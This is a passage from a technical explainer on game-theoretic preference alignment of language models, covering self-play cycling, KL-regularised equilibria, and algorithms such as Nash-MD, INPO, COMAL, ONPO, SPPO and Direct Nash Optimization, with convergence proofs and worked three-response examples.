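| 1 | 34.4%, 35.5%, 30.1% | 52.4% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 60.5%, 26.1%, 13.4% | 52.6% | 43.3%, 35.1%, 21.6% | 53.1% |
| 20 | 69.1%, 7.2%, 23.7% | 55.1% | 55.9%, 25.3%, 18.7% | 51.9% |
| 30 | 39.0%, 8.1%, 52.9% | 57.4% | 56.3%, 19.0%, 24.8% | 50.9% |
| 40 | 24.2%, 42.5%, 33.3% | 54.7% | 49.4%, 19.2%, 31.4% | 50.4% |

B leads at first, then A, then C, and after 40 updates B leads again, as each leader is replaced by the response that beats it. But the average comes close to the equilibrium of 50%, 20% and 30%. The total regret after 40 rounds is 0.18 of a win, so the best rival wins only 50.4% of the time against the average.

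The current policy not only circles but drifts outwards, and a short calculation shows why. Let w(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) be the win rate of response y against the current policy. The equilibrium policy π* mixes all three responses, so it ties with every policy, and its average of w is one half. The update therefore changes the divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy by

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log E_{y∼π_t}[exp(η · w(y))] − η/2.

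The average of w under π_t is also one half, because a policy ties with itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the right side is never negative, and no step moves the policy closer to the equilibrium. Over the 40 updates, the divergence grows from 0.07 to 0.18.

A smaller η reduces the drift but not the circling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of no-regret algorithms in the limit of infinitely small steps. It proves that when the equilibrium mixes all the options, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. Play can settle at an equilibrium only if the game has a single equilibrium that does not mix. In the preference game without ties, that equilibrium is a Condorcet winner, so the circling occurs on prompts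 where the equilibrium is a mixture.

In *COMAL* (2024), Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues found the same outward drift when they simulated another three-response cycle. Sampling can make the drift worse. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players who learn only from each other's sampled moves spend most of their time near policies that always give one response, even in rock-paper-scissors.

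The average is more robust. The standard theory requires η to shrink in proportion to 1/√T. But Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that a related algorithm, gradient descent with a large fixed step, also keeps regret on the order of √T in a class of games that includes the three-group example. Their setting also has both players start from the same policy and use the same rule.

### Why developers cannot easily use the average

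With three possible responses, averaging policies means averaging the probabilities they give each response. A language model has too many possible responses to list, and their probabilities exist only as the output of a network. Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their probabilities.

A developer can get an exact average by saving the model after every update and picking one saved copy at random for each prompt. Forty copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 640 gigabytes, and all of them must be ready to answer. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls the storage and running costs prohibitive, and *COMAL* reports no known case of anyone averaging several language models this way.

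In practice, developers deploy a single version of the model, so its behaviour depends on when they stop training. In the three-group example, a developer who stops after 20 updates gets a model that gives A 69% of the time and B 7%. After 40 updates with the same annotators, the model gives A 24% of the time and B 42%. The practical version of SPO also returns a single policy, the one that does best on validation data, rather than the average to which the theorem applies. Later algorithms change the update so that the final policy converges.

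### What the experiments tested

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a choice among three options and on simulated robot-control tasks, with a program rather than human annotators supplying all the preferences. They did not test it on language models. In the practical algorithm, each attempt at a task receives a reward equal to the share of recent attempts it beats, typically among the last 10 to 100. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises this reward. Recent attempts can serve as opponents because the task is always the same. A language model receives different prompts, so the developer must sample at least two responses to each prompt and compare them. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgements, while a reward model computes only eight scores.

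The baseline was stronger than ordinary RLHF because its reward model kept training on new comparisons as the policy changed. In theory, if the developer updates the reward model often enough, training behaves much like self-play, since the reward model's implicit opponent changes too.

In the first test, three groups made up different shares of the population. Each group's preferences were consistent, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. As in Munos and colleagues' example, each group cared about only one of the three contests, so the equilibrium was easy to calculate. Over 50 million steps, SPO's choices matched the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of group sizes. The policy trained with a reward model typically ended up choosing one option nearly every time.

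The figures for SPO are averages over all of training, so they confirm the theorem about the average but don't show that the final policy was close to the equilibrium. The reward-model result depended on how often the reward model was updated. Less frequent updates made the policy settle on an arbitrary option too early, and more frequent ones made training unstable, so a better-tuned reward model might still follow the equilibrium on average.

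The second cyclic test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A run lost to runs that ended in the 45-degree sector just ahead of its end point, and runs that ended further from the centre had an advantage, up to a distance of 10. Nobody could calculate the exact equilibrium, but by symmetry it should spread the end points evenly around a circle. During training with SPO, the robot's end point swept around full circles with a radius of about 10. This matches the equilibrium on average, but the robot favoured different directions at different times, which is an example of the cycling problem.

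Other tests had no cycles. When the program always preferred the run with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method. This is evidence that self-play doesn't waste effort when a good reward exists. SPO also did better when the goal was to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the total for the last quarter of the run below a limit. However, the reward model in that test scored each moment separately and added up the scores, so it could not represent a rule about only one part of a run. A reward model for language scores the whole response, so it doesn't have this limitation.

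In tests with noisy labels, where the program reversed each preference with a fixed probability, SPO performed about as well as reward models on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues attribute the worse results to the lack of a learned model in their version of SPO, which used each noisy verdict directly, while a reward model averages over many verdicts. They suggest that training a preference model during self-play might close the gap, but they did not test this.

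## Making the final policy converge

In self-play, only the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium, but developers deploy a single model. The KL penalty, which they usually add anyway, makes the final policy converge, but it also changes the game and therefore moves the equilibrium. Several later algorithms are designed to make the final policy converge to the original equilibrium.

### The regularised game

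In the KL-regularised preference game, a KL penalty discourages both players from moving away from the reference policy, π_ref. The first player's payoff, P_τ(π ≻ π′), is its win rate minus τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) plus τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref). Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty besides convergence. A preference model may be more accurate on responses that the reference policy tends to produce, and developers may already know that the reference policy is safe.

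Let π_τ be the equilibrium policy of this game, as distinct from the original equilibrium π*. As its own best reply, it satisfies the fixed-point condition

π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_τ) / τ).

Only one policy can satisfy this condition. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both do. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = (P(y ≻ π₁) − P(y ≻ π₂)) / τ + constant.

Now multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and add up over all responses. The constant drops out because both policies sum to one. The left side becomes KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁), and the right side becomes

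(P(π₁ ≻ π₁) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂)) / τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2) / τ = 0.

KL divergences are never negative, so both must be zero and the two policies are the same. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation for both players at once, which also rules out equilibria where the players use different policies.

The table shows the regularised equilibrium of the three-group example when the reference policy gives all three responses equally often.

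| τ | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Best rival | Rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% | Always B | 52.8% |
| 0.1 | 44%, 32%, 24% | Always A | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 51%, 21%, 28% | Always A | 50.3% |
| No penalty | 50%, 20%, 30% | None | 50.0% |

### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues' algorithm for the regularised game is called Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of update rules that includes the multiplicative weights update from the previous section. Each round has three steps:

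1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture: w_t(y) = P(y ≻ π̃_t).
3. Update from the mixture: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · w_t(y)).

The mixture is geometric, so it averages log-probabilities. With ητ = 0.1, the current policy has 90% of the weight in this average and the reference policy has 10%. Without the mixing, the algorithm would be plain self-play.

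The step size shrinks according to η_t = 2 / (τ(t + 2)), counting rounds from t = 0. The reference policy's weight is therefore 100% in the first round, 50% in the third and 2% in the 99th. The first round does not use the initial policy and returns the best reply to the reference policy.

The convergence proof follows the distance D_t = KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) through one round. Mixing changes it to

KL(π_τ ‖ π̃_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t + ητ · (KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̃_t ‖ π_ref)),

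and the update then gives

D_{t+1} ≤ KL(π_τ ‖ π̃_t) + η · (1/2 − P(π_τ ≻ π̃_t)) + 2η².

When we combine the two lines, the penalties and the win rate add up to η · (1/2 − P_τ(π_τ ≻ π̃_t)). This is never positive, because no rival beats the equilibrium policy in the regularised game. What remains is

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_t τ) · D_t + 2η_t².

Each round thus removes a fraction ητ of the distance and adds an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size, the guarantee would never get below 2η/τ, which is why the steps have to shrink. Under the schedule above, D₁ is at most 2/τ², and induction gives

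KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

This bound applies to the last policy and does not depend on the number of possible responses.

### What the bound predicts

For τ = 0.1, the bound is 800 / (T + 1), so guaranteeing a KL distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 iterations. At that distance, the policy's probability for any set of responses is within about 7 percentage points of the equilibrium's. Halving τ quadruples the number of iterations required.

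The guarantee holds for all possible preferences, so a particular case may need far fewer iterations. In the three-group example with τ = 0.1, the reference policy starts at a distance of 0.031, and the first four Nash-MD updates reduce this to 0.028, 0.017, 0.011 and 0.007. Four updates are enough in this very small and easy problem.

The requirement of 80,000 iterations is also partly due to a loose step in the proof. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma allows an error term of η²/8 instead of 2η². The same induction then gives 1 / (2τ²(T + 1)), which reduces the requirement to about 5,000 iterations.

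The original bound is uninformative early in training. Since the reference policy cannot beat π_τ in the regularised game, P(π_τ ≻ π_ref) − τ · KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) must be at least 1/2. The probability is at most 1, so KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) is at most 1/(2τ), which is 5 for τ = 0.1. The original bound does not fall below 5 until after about 160 iterations.

The theorem also does not predict how long a language model takes to train. Each iteration in the theorem uses the exact win rate of every possible response and sets every probability exactly. A gradient step on a network does neither, so 80,000 iterations do not correspond to any particular number of training steps.

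The mixture is a further obstacle, because computing it exactly would require summing over every possible response. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two policies' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different policy. Suppose both policies start with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and "No" is always the whole response. After "Yes", the current policy gives two possible continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reference policy reverses these probabilities. An equal geometric mixture of whole responses starts with "Yes" only 37.5% of the time, because the two policies assign different probabilities to both of the longer responses. A token-by-token mixture starts with "Yes" 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference on convergence for future work.

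### Using the current policy as the opponent

A simpler algorithm keeps the pull towards the reference policy but computes win rates against the current policy instead of the mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which Yuheng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is based on this update. If π_t is the regularised equilibrium, the update leaves it unchanged for any η. Nash-MD lacks this property because its opponent, the mixture, generally differs from the equilibrium policy.

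INPO's update can therefore use a constant step size. In *COMAL*, Liu and colleagues prove that if η is at most τ / (τ² + 0.5), each iteration multiplies the upper bound on the KL distance by 1 − ητ/2. Researchers call this a linear rate, although the bound falls exponentially. With τ = 0.1 and the largest permitted step, the bound falls by about 1% per iteration. Training starts from the reference policy, at a distance of at most 5, so the bound reaches 0.01 after about 630 iterations.

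Convergence therefore does not require the mixed opponent, and the guarantee is much stronger without it. Munos and colleagues report an earlier guarantee for a related method with the same update, but it depended on the smallest probability the reference policy assigns to any response, which is tiny for a language model. Liu and colleagues' rate does not depend on that probability.

### The objection to changing the game

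Both algorithms approach π_τ, which can lose to some rivals in plain comparisons. Liu and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for using the game, which is to guarantee winning at least half the time against any rival. In the three-group example the loss is small, but it can be large when the reference policy rarely produces the response that people prefer. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B, and the reference policy gives A 1% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives A only 17% of the time, and a rival that always gives A wins 75% of comparisons with it.

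A smaller τ reduces the loss but slows convergence. Liu and colleagues calculate that a developer who sets τ in proportion to the acceptable loss ε can reach that loss in roughly 1/ε² iterations. But the constants are unfavourable for language models. A rival that always gives response y can exceed a win rate of one half by at most τ · log(1/π_ref(y)). If y has 200 tokens and the reference policy gives each of them a probability of 0.6, the logarithm is about 102. Guaranteeing that this rival wins no more than about 52.5% of the time then requires a τ of about 0.00025. With that τ, reaching a KL distance of 0.01 could take nearly 13 billion iterations of Nash-MD, or about 200 million of INPO's update.

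The seriousness of the objection depends on why developers add the penalty. If the preference model is unreliable far from the reference policy, the rivals that beat π_τ may win only because of the model's errors, and the penalty is a sensible safeguard. But if developers add it only to stop the cycling, they have changed the goal to suit the algorithm.

### Moving the reference policy

Liu and colleagues propose COMAL (convergent meta-alignment algorithm). It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. The idea comes from Arkadi Nemirovski's conceptual prox method of 2004, and a related approach helped to train an AI system for the board game Stratego.

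Let π_new be the equilibrium of the regularised game around the current reference policy. The fixed-point condition gives the logarithm of π_new(y) / π_ref(y) as P(y ≻ π_new) / τ minus a constant. Averaging this once under π* and once under π_new, and then subtracting, gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_new) = KL(π_new ‖ π_ref) + (P(π* ≻ π_new) − 1/2) / τ.

Neither term on the right can be negative, because π* wins at least half the time against any policy. Each round therefore brings the reference policy closer to the original equilibrium, or leaves it where it is. This holds for every positive τ, so the developer never has to shrink the penalty.

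With η = 1/τ, the fixed-point condition looks almost the same as plain self-play:

- Self-play: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))
- COMAL: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1}))

The opponent is now the new policy instead of the old one, which makes self-play drift inward instead of outward. Because π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the equation, each round needs its own inner loop to find it. The table shows COMAL on the three-group example with τ = 0.1.

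| Rounds | Policy (A, B, C) | KL distance from the original equilibrium | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.069 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 43.9%, 32.3%, 23.8% | 0.038 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 52.8%, 25.5%, 21.7% | 0.022 | 51.7% |
| 3 | 56.7%, 19.8%, 23.5% | 0.012 | 50.7% |
| 4 | 56.0%, 16.9%, 27.1% | 0.008 | 51.4% |

As the policy spirals inwards, its KL distance falls in every round, but the best rival's win rate rises slightly in the fourth. A developer who monitors only win rates might therefore stop too early.

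Liu and colleagues simulated a preference cycle with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. Two training methods that approximate self-play circled, as self-play itself did. DPO, repeated on fresh comparisons, jumped between policies that each gave a single response nearly every time. INPO converged, but not to the original equilibrium, which only COMAL reached.

The convergence theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. This is a very strong assumption for a language model, because the initial model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the equilibrium would have to give nonsense some probability too. Liu and colleagues call the assumption mild, and it is weaker than what some earlier proofs required.

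The assumption also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner and no ties, but then the identity above is enough to prove convergence. If y is the Condorcet winner, then KL(π* ‖ π) = −log π(y). Each round raises log π(y) by at least (P(y ≻ π_new) − 1/2) / τ, and this gain shrinks to zero only as π(y) approaches 1. Neither the assumption nor this argument covers an equilibrium that mixes some responses and leaves out others, which one would expect when preferences form a cycle among a few good answers.

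*Magnetic Preference Optimization* also moves the reference policy, which Wang and colleagues call the magnet. Their inner loop penalises distance from both the magnet and the previous policy. In theory, each step divides the KL distance from the regularised equilibrium by 1 + ητ if η is small enough. Because it is hard to tell when the inner loop has converged, they move the magnet after a fixed number of steps.

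Wang and colleagues report a linear convergence rate, but it applies only within each regularised game. Neither their theorems on reaching the original game's equilibrium nor COMAL's main theorem gives a rate. Liu and colleagues criticise the magnetic method's theory for requiring an exact solution to every regularised game, which would take infinitely many steps, but Wang and colleagues mention an extension to approximate solutions. COMAL's theorem allows errors that shrink at least as fast as 1/t⁴ in round t, so the number of steps spent on each regularised game only has to grow with log t.

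Moving the reference policy also removes the fixed limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this could make training unstable or degrade the model. A developer who relies on the penalty to guard against errors in the preference model would need another safeguard.

### Extragradient and mirror-prox steps

The inner loop is expensive, and two ordinary updates can approximate its result. The extragradient method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, first takes a trial step against the current policy. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy:

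- Trial step: π_trial(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))
- Real step: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_trial))

The trial policy replaces the unknown π_{t+1} in the COMAL update. Near the equilibrium of the three-group example, with η = 2, each update of plain self-play increases the KL distance by about 3%, while each extragradient update reduces it by about 3%. Each extragradient update requires a second set of win rates. Nemirovski's mirror-prox generalises the extragradient method to other ways of measuring distance, including the KL divergence.

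*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies the extragradient method to the regularised game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which all three also worked on, lists a last-iterate rate for EGPO in the original game of roughly 1/ε iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring exploitability down to ε. Exploitability is the margin by which the best rival beats the policy, so 0.05 means that this rival wins 52.5% to 47.5%.

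The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε comes from larger steps. In INPO's update, the pull of the penalty has to outweigh the outward drift, so η can be at most about 2τ, and each iteration removes only a fraction τ² of the distance. Extragradient steps do not drift outwards, so they can stay the same size as τ shrinks, and each removes a fraction proportional to τ.

Nash Mirror Prox, which Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses mirror-prox steps in the regularised game. Its last policy approaches that game's equilibrium at a linear rate. As with Nash-MD and INPO, this equilibrium may differ noticeably from the original game's unless τ is very small.

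### Optimistic updates without a penalty

Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids the second set of win rates by using the previous round's win rates as a forecast. Let w_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t). The update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · (2w_t(y) − w_{t−1}(y))).

The rule counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones. If a response's win rate has just fallen from 55% to 52%, the update treats it as 49%, as though the decline will continue. When the policy is cycling, this correction makes it turn earlier. Near the equilibrium of the three-group example, again with η = 2, each update reduces the KL distance by about 3%. This matches the reduction from an extragradient update but needs only one set of win rates.

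Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, apply this rule to language models as optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO). They prove that the average policy's exploitability falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain self-play. Their printed bound is 4√D / T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting policy.

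That bound cannot be right when D is large. Because the step size is at most 1/2, even a response that everyone prefers may need at least 2D updates before the policy gives it noticeably often. Until then, a rival that always gives this response wins nearly every comparison. The standard regret argument gives a bound of 4D / T instead, which is still a large improvement. For the 1,000-token responses in the previous section, D is about 11,500 if all responses start out equally likely. It then takes about 920,000 updates, instead of 74 million, to guarantee that no rival wins more than 52.5% of the time.

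Zhang and colleagues also show that ONPO's final policy converges at a linear rate if the original game has only one equilibrium. This condition can easily fail for language models. If annotators treat two wordings as interchangeable and an equilibrium includes either of them, shifting probability between the two doesn't make the policy beatable, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

Instead of assuming that the equilibrium is unique, Chen and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. They prove that optimistic multiplicative weights then converges to an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate, after an initial phase in which the policy may still oscillate. Their analysis tracks how responses that have become extremely rare can recover, since the probability of such a response grows exponentially once it starts to win against the current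 policy.

The initial phase can be extremely long in theory. The bound on its length grows with n²/p⁶, where n is the number of responses and p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 100 responses, p is at most 0.01, so this factor is at least 10¹⁶. In the earlier proof by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues, it was at least 10⁸⁰⁰. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that, for a broad class of algorithms including this one, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two options. A linear rate therefore describes how the policy eventually converges in a given game, but does not limit how long a developer may have to wait.

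### The guarantees compared

The table lists either the convergence rate over T iterations or the number of iterations needed to reach an exploitability of ε. It omits constants and logarithmic factors except for Nash-MD.

| Algorithm | Target equilibrium | Average or last policy | Rate | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Original | Average | Exploitability of order 1/√T | Step size suited to T |
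| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | KL distance at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | Exact geometric mixture |
| INPO, original analysis | Regularised | Average | Exploitability of order 1/√T | Bounded log-ratios to the reference policy |
| INPO's update, COMAL analysis | Regularised | Last | Linear | Step size at most τ/(τ² + 0.5) |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Original | Last | Linear within each regularised game, no overall rate | Accurate solution of each regularised game |
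| COMAL | Original | Last | No overall rate | An equilibrium that includes every response |
| EGPO | Regularised | Last | Linear | Fixed τ |
| EGPO | Original | Last | 1/ε iterations | τ shrinks with ε |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Regularised | Last | Linear | Fixed τ |
| ONPO | Original | Average | Exploitability of order 1/T | Small enough step size |
| ONPO | Original | Last | Linear | A single equilibrium |
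| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last | Linear after an initial phase | An equilibrium that includes every response |

Published comparisons of these algorithms partly disagree. Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD as converging linearly, although the Nash-MD theorem gives a rate of 1/T. They list ONPO as converging only on average, but Zhang and colleagues also prove that the last policy converges. They attribute a rate of 1/ε² in the original game to Magnetic Preference Optimization, but that rate does not appear in Wang and colleagues' main theorems.

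All the rates in the table apply to tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every response, and to exact preference probabilities. COMAL relaxes this only slightly by allowing approximate inner solutions, because their errors must vanish over time. Language-model training uses neither tabular policies nor exact preference probabilities, so none of these theorems guarantees that it will converge.

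Errors in the preference model also limit what faster convergence can achieve. If the model's probabilities are off by up to five percentage points, a policy that no rival beats under the model can still lose 55% to 45% with real annotators. Reducing exploitability under the model from 0.01 to 0.0001 then barely improves the guarantee on how the policy performs with those annotators.

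## From the algorithms to language-model training

A developer cannot apply the previous section's updates exactly to a language model, because they can change the model's probabilities only through its parameters and can compare only a few sampled responses. Each method below uses a different approximation to turn one of the updates into a loss on sampled responses.

### Preferences for newly written responses

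The policy generates new responses throughout training, so no stored dataset contains labels for them. Munos and colleagues train a preference model to supply these labels. They prompt a language model with a text, two numbered summaries and an instruction to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. They pass the network's raw output for one fixed token through the logistic function and treat the result as P(y ≻ y′). They then fine-tune the network to minimise −E[log P(y_w ≻ y_l)] on 92,820 human comparisons. Reward-model training uses the same loss but adds the assumption that the probability comes from a difference between two scores.

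On a high-confidence test set of fairly clear cases, the best 3-billion-parameter preference model agreed with human judgements about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. Increasing the size to 11 billion parameters raised agreement only slightly.

A developer can instead prompt a strong existing model to act as the judge. People can also judge directly, because the policy gradient below works with a single yes-or-no human label in place of P(y ≻ y′), but they would have to answer while training is running.

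Because a win rate requires an opponent, each prompt needs at least two samples. A single reply from the opponent gives a noisy estimate that is right on average. In the three-group example, B wins 50% of the time against the equilibrium policy, but comparing it with one sampled reply gives 35%, 50% or 75%. Comparing K responses with one another reduces the noise but requires K(K − 1)/2 comparisons.

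### The policy gradient of Nash-MD-PG

Nash-MD-PG is Munos and colleagues' version of Nash-MD for neural networks. For each prompt, the current policy π produces a response y and the opponent produces y′. The developer then moves the parameters in the direction

∇log π(y) · (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y))).

The first factor is the direction that makes y more likely. The bracket is positive if y's advantage over the opponent outweighs the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Subtracting 1/2 makes the gradient estimates less variable. It doesn't change their average, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

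In Nash-MD-PG, the opponent is a token-by-token mixture of the current and reference policies. Unlike the tabular algorithm, Nash-MD-PG keeps the reference policy's weight fixed at λ and takes one gradient step per round instead of fully solving that round's maximisation problem.

The fixed weight also changes the policy that training can converge to. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the equilibrium of a regularised game with penalty τ / (1 − λ) is then the mixture rather than the trained policy. The trained policy is the best reply to this mixture under the original penalty. The table shows the effect in the three-group example with exact mixtures, τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability.

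| λ | Opponent | Trained policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Current policy | 44%, 32%, 24% |
| 0.25 | Mixture | 44%, 34%, 22% |
| 1 | Reference policy | 37%, 44%, 19% |

The first row is the regularised equilibrium. The last row is the best reply to a fixed opponent and favours B, the Borda winner. A small λ therefore changes the result only slightly in this example.

Munos and colleagues also try Nash-EMA-PG, in which the opponent's parameters are a moving average of the policy's earlier parameters. This opponent only approximates a mixture of past policies.

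### A squared loss on pairs: online IPO and IPO-MD

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, trains on labelled pairs as DPO does. Let s(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) measure how far training has raised the probability of y. The IPO loss is

L_IPO(π) = E[(s(y_w) − s(y_l) − 1/(2τ))²].

If a share P(y ≻ y′) of labels favours y, the average loss for this pair is smallest when s(y) − s(y′) = (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2) / τ. This keeps the gap finite even when every label favours y. When preferences form a cycle, no s can match every pair. If both responses come from the same policy μ, the best least-squares fit is

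s(y) = P(y ≻ μ) / τ + constant.

The minimiser is therefore the best reply to μ under the KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, μ never changes, and IPO tends towards the Borda winner, as a fitted reward does. If all three responses are equally common in the data, IPO gives the policy in the last row of the table.

Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy and computes the gradient as if the sampling distribution were fixed. Training can then converge only to a policy that is its own best reply, which is the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected gradient points in the same direction as that of Nash-MD-PG with λ = 0, so both are forms of self-play. Unlike Nash-MD-PG, online IPO changes the probabilities of both responses in each pair, which can make the gradient estimate less noisy. Calandriello and colleagues also weight the loss for each ordering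 of a pair by the preference model's probability, which removes the noise from drawing a single label.

IPO-MD draws both responses from the mixture used in Nash-MD-PG. The two methods have the same fixed point for the same λ, but their gradients differ when λ is above zero because IPO-MD averages over the mixture's responses. In a summarisation test with a 770-million-parameter policy, a language-model judge preferred online IPO and IPO-MD to Nash-MD-PG about 61–62% of the time. Online IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable.

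Using fresh samples with the DPO loss does not have the same effect. With two responses, DPO fits a gap in s equal to the log-odds of the preference divided by τ, while online IPO fits a gap of (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2) / τ. These gaps are equal only when the preference is evenly split. For an 80–20 preference with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, online IPO gives the preferred response 95% of the time and online DPO gives it more than 99.9% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is a fixed point of online DPO, so fresh samples do not by themselves make DPO a method for solving the preference game.

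### Regression on win rates: SPPO and INPO

Another approach is to train the network to reproduce a complete self-play update. In logarithms, the update is

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

Here Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it requires a sum over every possible response.

SPPO, the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replaces log Z with η/2 and minimises

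(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))².

In each round, the current policy generates K responses to a prompt. A preference model compares them with one another, and P̂ is each response's average win rate within this group. The estimate therefore depends on the few other responses the policy happened to generate.

The approximation log Z ≈ η/2 works well for small steps. In the three-group example with equal starting probabilities, log Z exceeds η/2 by only 0.003 when η = 2, but by 2.4 when η = 100. With η = 100, SPPO's targets would multiply A's probability by 5.3, B's by 28 and C's by 0.007, so the new probabilities would add up to 11 instead of 1. The network cannot match all of these targets at once and can only fit them approximately.

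*S-SPPO* (2026) raises a different objection, that SPPO's targets don't account for how different the winning and losing responses are. It adjusts the preference margin according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.

The partition function can also be removed exactly. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the update for y′ from the update for y cancels it:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π_{t+1}(y′) / π_t(y′)) = η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)).

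INPO uses this cancellation for its update, which also includes a pull towards the reference policy. Define

h(y, y′) = log(π(y) / π(y′)) − (1 − ητ) · log(π_t(y) / π_t(y′)) − ητ · log(π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)).

The exact update makes h(y, y′) equal to η times the difference between the two win rates. Instead of estimating either win rate, INPO samples both responses from π_t, obtains one label for the pair and minimises (h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)². As in IPO, a least-squares fit over many pairs recovers the win rates.

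When η = 1/τ, INPO's loss has the same form as online IPO's. However, INPO trains on a batch from a frozen policy before collecting new responses, while online IPO can collect new ones after every gradient step. INPO's shortcut also requires both responses to come from π_t, because the fit recovers win rates against whichever policy generated the responses.

### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same cancellation with a loss like DPO's. The method, DNO, works in large batches, each of which uses one frozen policy as the opponent. This design is meant to avoid two problems with earlier methods, the sample inefficiency of reinforcement learning and the need to collect new responses after every small update.

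In round t, the reward of a response is its win rate against the current policy, P(y ≻ π_t). For a pair of responses, let

- g* = P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t), the difference between their rewards
- g = (1/η) · [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_t(y′))], the difference implied by the new policy

The cancellation shows that the exact self-play update makes g equal to g* for every pair. DNO fits this relation by minimising a cross-entropy loss:

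L_DNO(π) = −E[σ(g*) · log σ(g) + σ(−g*) · log σ(−g)].

For each pair, the loss is lowest when g = g*. DPO uses a loss of the same form, with π_t as the reference policy, but treats every label as certain. DNO's targets are much softer because win rates differ by at most one, which keeps σ(g*) between 27% and 73%.

Because DNO calculates the win rates before fitting, the pairs do not have to come from π_t. A developer can include responses from a stronger model, but each response's win rate must still be calculated against π_t.

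The theory gives three guarantees. If every update is exact, the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, as in any no-regret self-play. Each new policy also beats its predecessor:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) / η.

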